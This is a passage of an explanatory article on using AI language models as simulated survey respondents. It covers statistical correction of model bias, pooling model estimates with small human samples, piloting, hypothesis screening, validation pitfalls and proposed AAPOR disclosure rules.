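The model predicted slightly less support among the 200 people than in the whole population (68% against 70%), so the method assumes that the sample is slightly less supportive by chance and adds 2 points to the interview result of 55%. If the model's predictions are poor, this adjustment adds noise. A refined version therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 0.5 would give an estimate of 56%, and a weight of zero would leave the interview result unchanged.

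The size of the benefit depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If its predictions correlate with people's answers at r, and the simulated population is very large, the interviews become as informative as

number of interviews / (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.2, like that of the digital twins, adding simulated answers to 200 interviews gives the same precision as 208 interviews alone. With a correlation of 0.35, it gives the precision of 228, a gain of 14%. Real gains have been about this size. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. In another study they cite, on two large social surveys, the gain was up to 14%.

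The method doesn't assume the model is accurate, but the people interviewed must represent the target population, and the model must not have been trained on their answers. The sample must also be large enough to estimate the model's error. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with that many interviews would still want the simulation.

A more basic limitation for a simulated debate is that the correction is a single number, −13 points, which doesn't identify the agents with the wrong opinion. To bring 10,000 agents from 70% to 57% support, a researcher could switch 1,300 of the 7,000 supporters at random. The overall percentage would then be right, but some of the switched agents would represent people who do support the policy, and many real opponents would still be simulated as supporters. Correcting each demographic group separately would improve the group averages, but the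 same problem would remain within each group.

### The best case for simulated respondents

Bang and colleagues make a strong argument for using models alongside interviews. They average the model's estimate with the human result instead of correcting the model's bias. If the model's estimate is as accurate as a survey of r people, and a researcher has interviewed n people, the best weighted average is as accurate as a survey of n + r people. On surveys that they had not used to set the weights, adding the model's estimate made 5 interviews as accurate as 29, 20 as accurate as 43, and 100 as accurate as 123.

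That is a large saving for a very small survey and almost nothing for a national poll of 1,000. Statistical calibration adds a percentage instead, so larger surveys gain more interviews. A 14% gain would turn 5 interviews into fewer than 6, but 1,000 into 1,140. The simple average is also riskier on any particular question, because it leaves part of the model's bias in the estimate.

Real results help even more when they are included in the prompt. On the weekly American polls, giving the best model the real results of three other questions from the same survey made it as informative as 39 respondents, up from 31. Giving it the results from half the survey raised that to 51.

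Bang and colleagues attribute this to errors that a model repeats on related questions. Suppose a model puts one senator's approval at 40% and another's at 50%, and a poll then finds that the first senator has 30%. If the model overestimated both by the same 10 points, the second senator's approval should be 40%. The gain was more than fivefold for the strongest models when the prompt included another question from the same series, such as a series of ratings of politicians. Without such a question, the gain was 28% to 41% for four strong models.

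The same approach works for groups. The best model's estimates for a demographic or political group were as accurate as a survey of 27 people from that group, while assuming that the group agreed with the public as a whole was as accurate as a survey of 15. When the prompt included the real result for the whole public, the model's estimates were as accurate as a survey of 163. A pollster could therefore interview a general sample and use the model to estimate how groups differ from it. The model seems to estimate those differences fairly well, at least on American political polls.

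Supporters can also point to piloting, where nobody treats the simulated answers as findings. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes how simulated respondents can reveal ambiguous wording and questions that send people to the wrong follow-up. A person can then check these faults, so the simulated answers don't need to have the right distribution.

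Using simulations to choose which hypotheses to test on people is less safe. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. If 10 of 100 hypotheses were true, simulations with both of those rates would show effects for about 8 of the true hypotheses and 75 of the false ones. About a tenth of the hypotheses that passed would then be true, the same proportion as before the screening. A model with fewer false positives would do better, and the size of the simulated effects might help rank the hypotheses.

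### What counts as validation

Many researchers show that a simulation matches human answers on some questions and then use it on others. Hullman and colleagues argue that this can't guarantee valid results, however good the match. The training text may include the test questions but not the new ones. Small errors can also distort a conclusion if they differ between the groups a researcher wants to compare. In one demonstration Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet the 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

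They accept such informal checks for exploratory work, but recommend human data and an explicit statistical correction for confirming a hypothesis. A researcher can also define a full set of questions in advance and test the model on a random sample of them. The measured accuracy then applies to the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of the answers. Few studies do anything similar. In a review of 53 comparisons between models and human participants, only one tested predictions on new scenarios.

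Rothschild and colleagues rate simulated answers as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, particularly when they replace people entirely. They recommend including at least some human respondents and checking whether the results change with the prompt, the model or the date. They also recommend checking correlations and subgroups as well as overall results, which would catch many of the failures that can go unnoticed when a simulated approval rating is accurate.

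The proposed disclosure rules would require researchers to report what the AI did, whether and how a human checked it, and how many people answered. They would not require the number of simulated respondents, because that number is a poor guide to data quality. A reader could easily mistake 10,000 simulated answers for a sample with a margin of error of one point. Data generated by AI should not be called a "poll" or a "survey". When the report came out in May 2026, AAPOR's members had not yet voted on adding the disclosure rules to its code.
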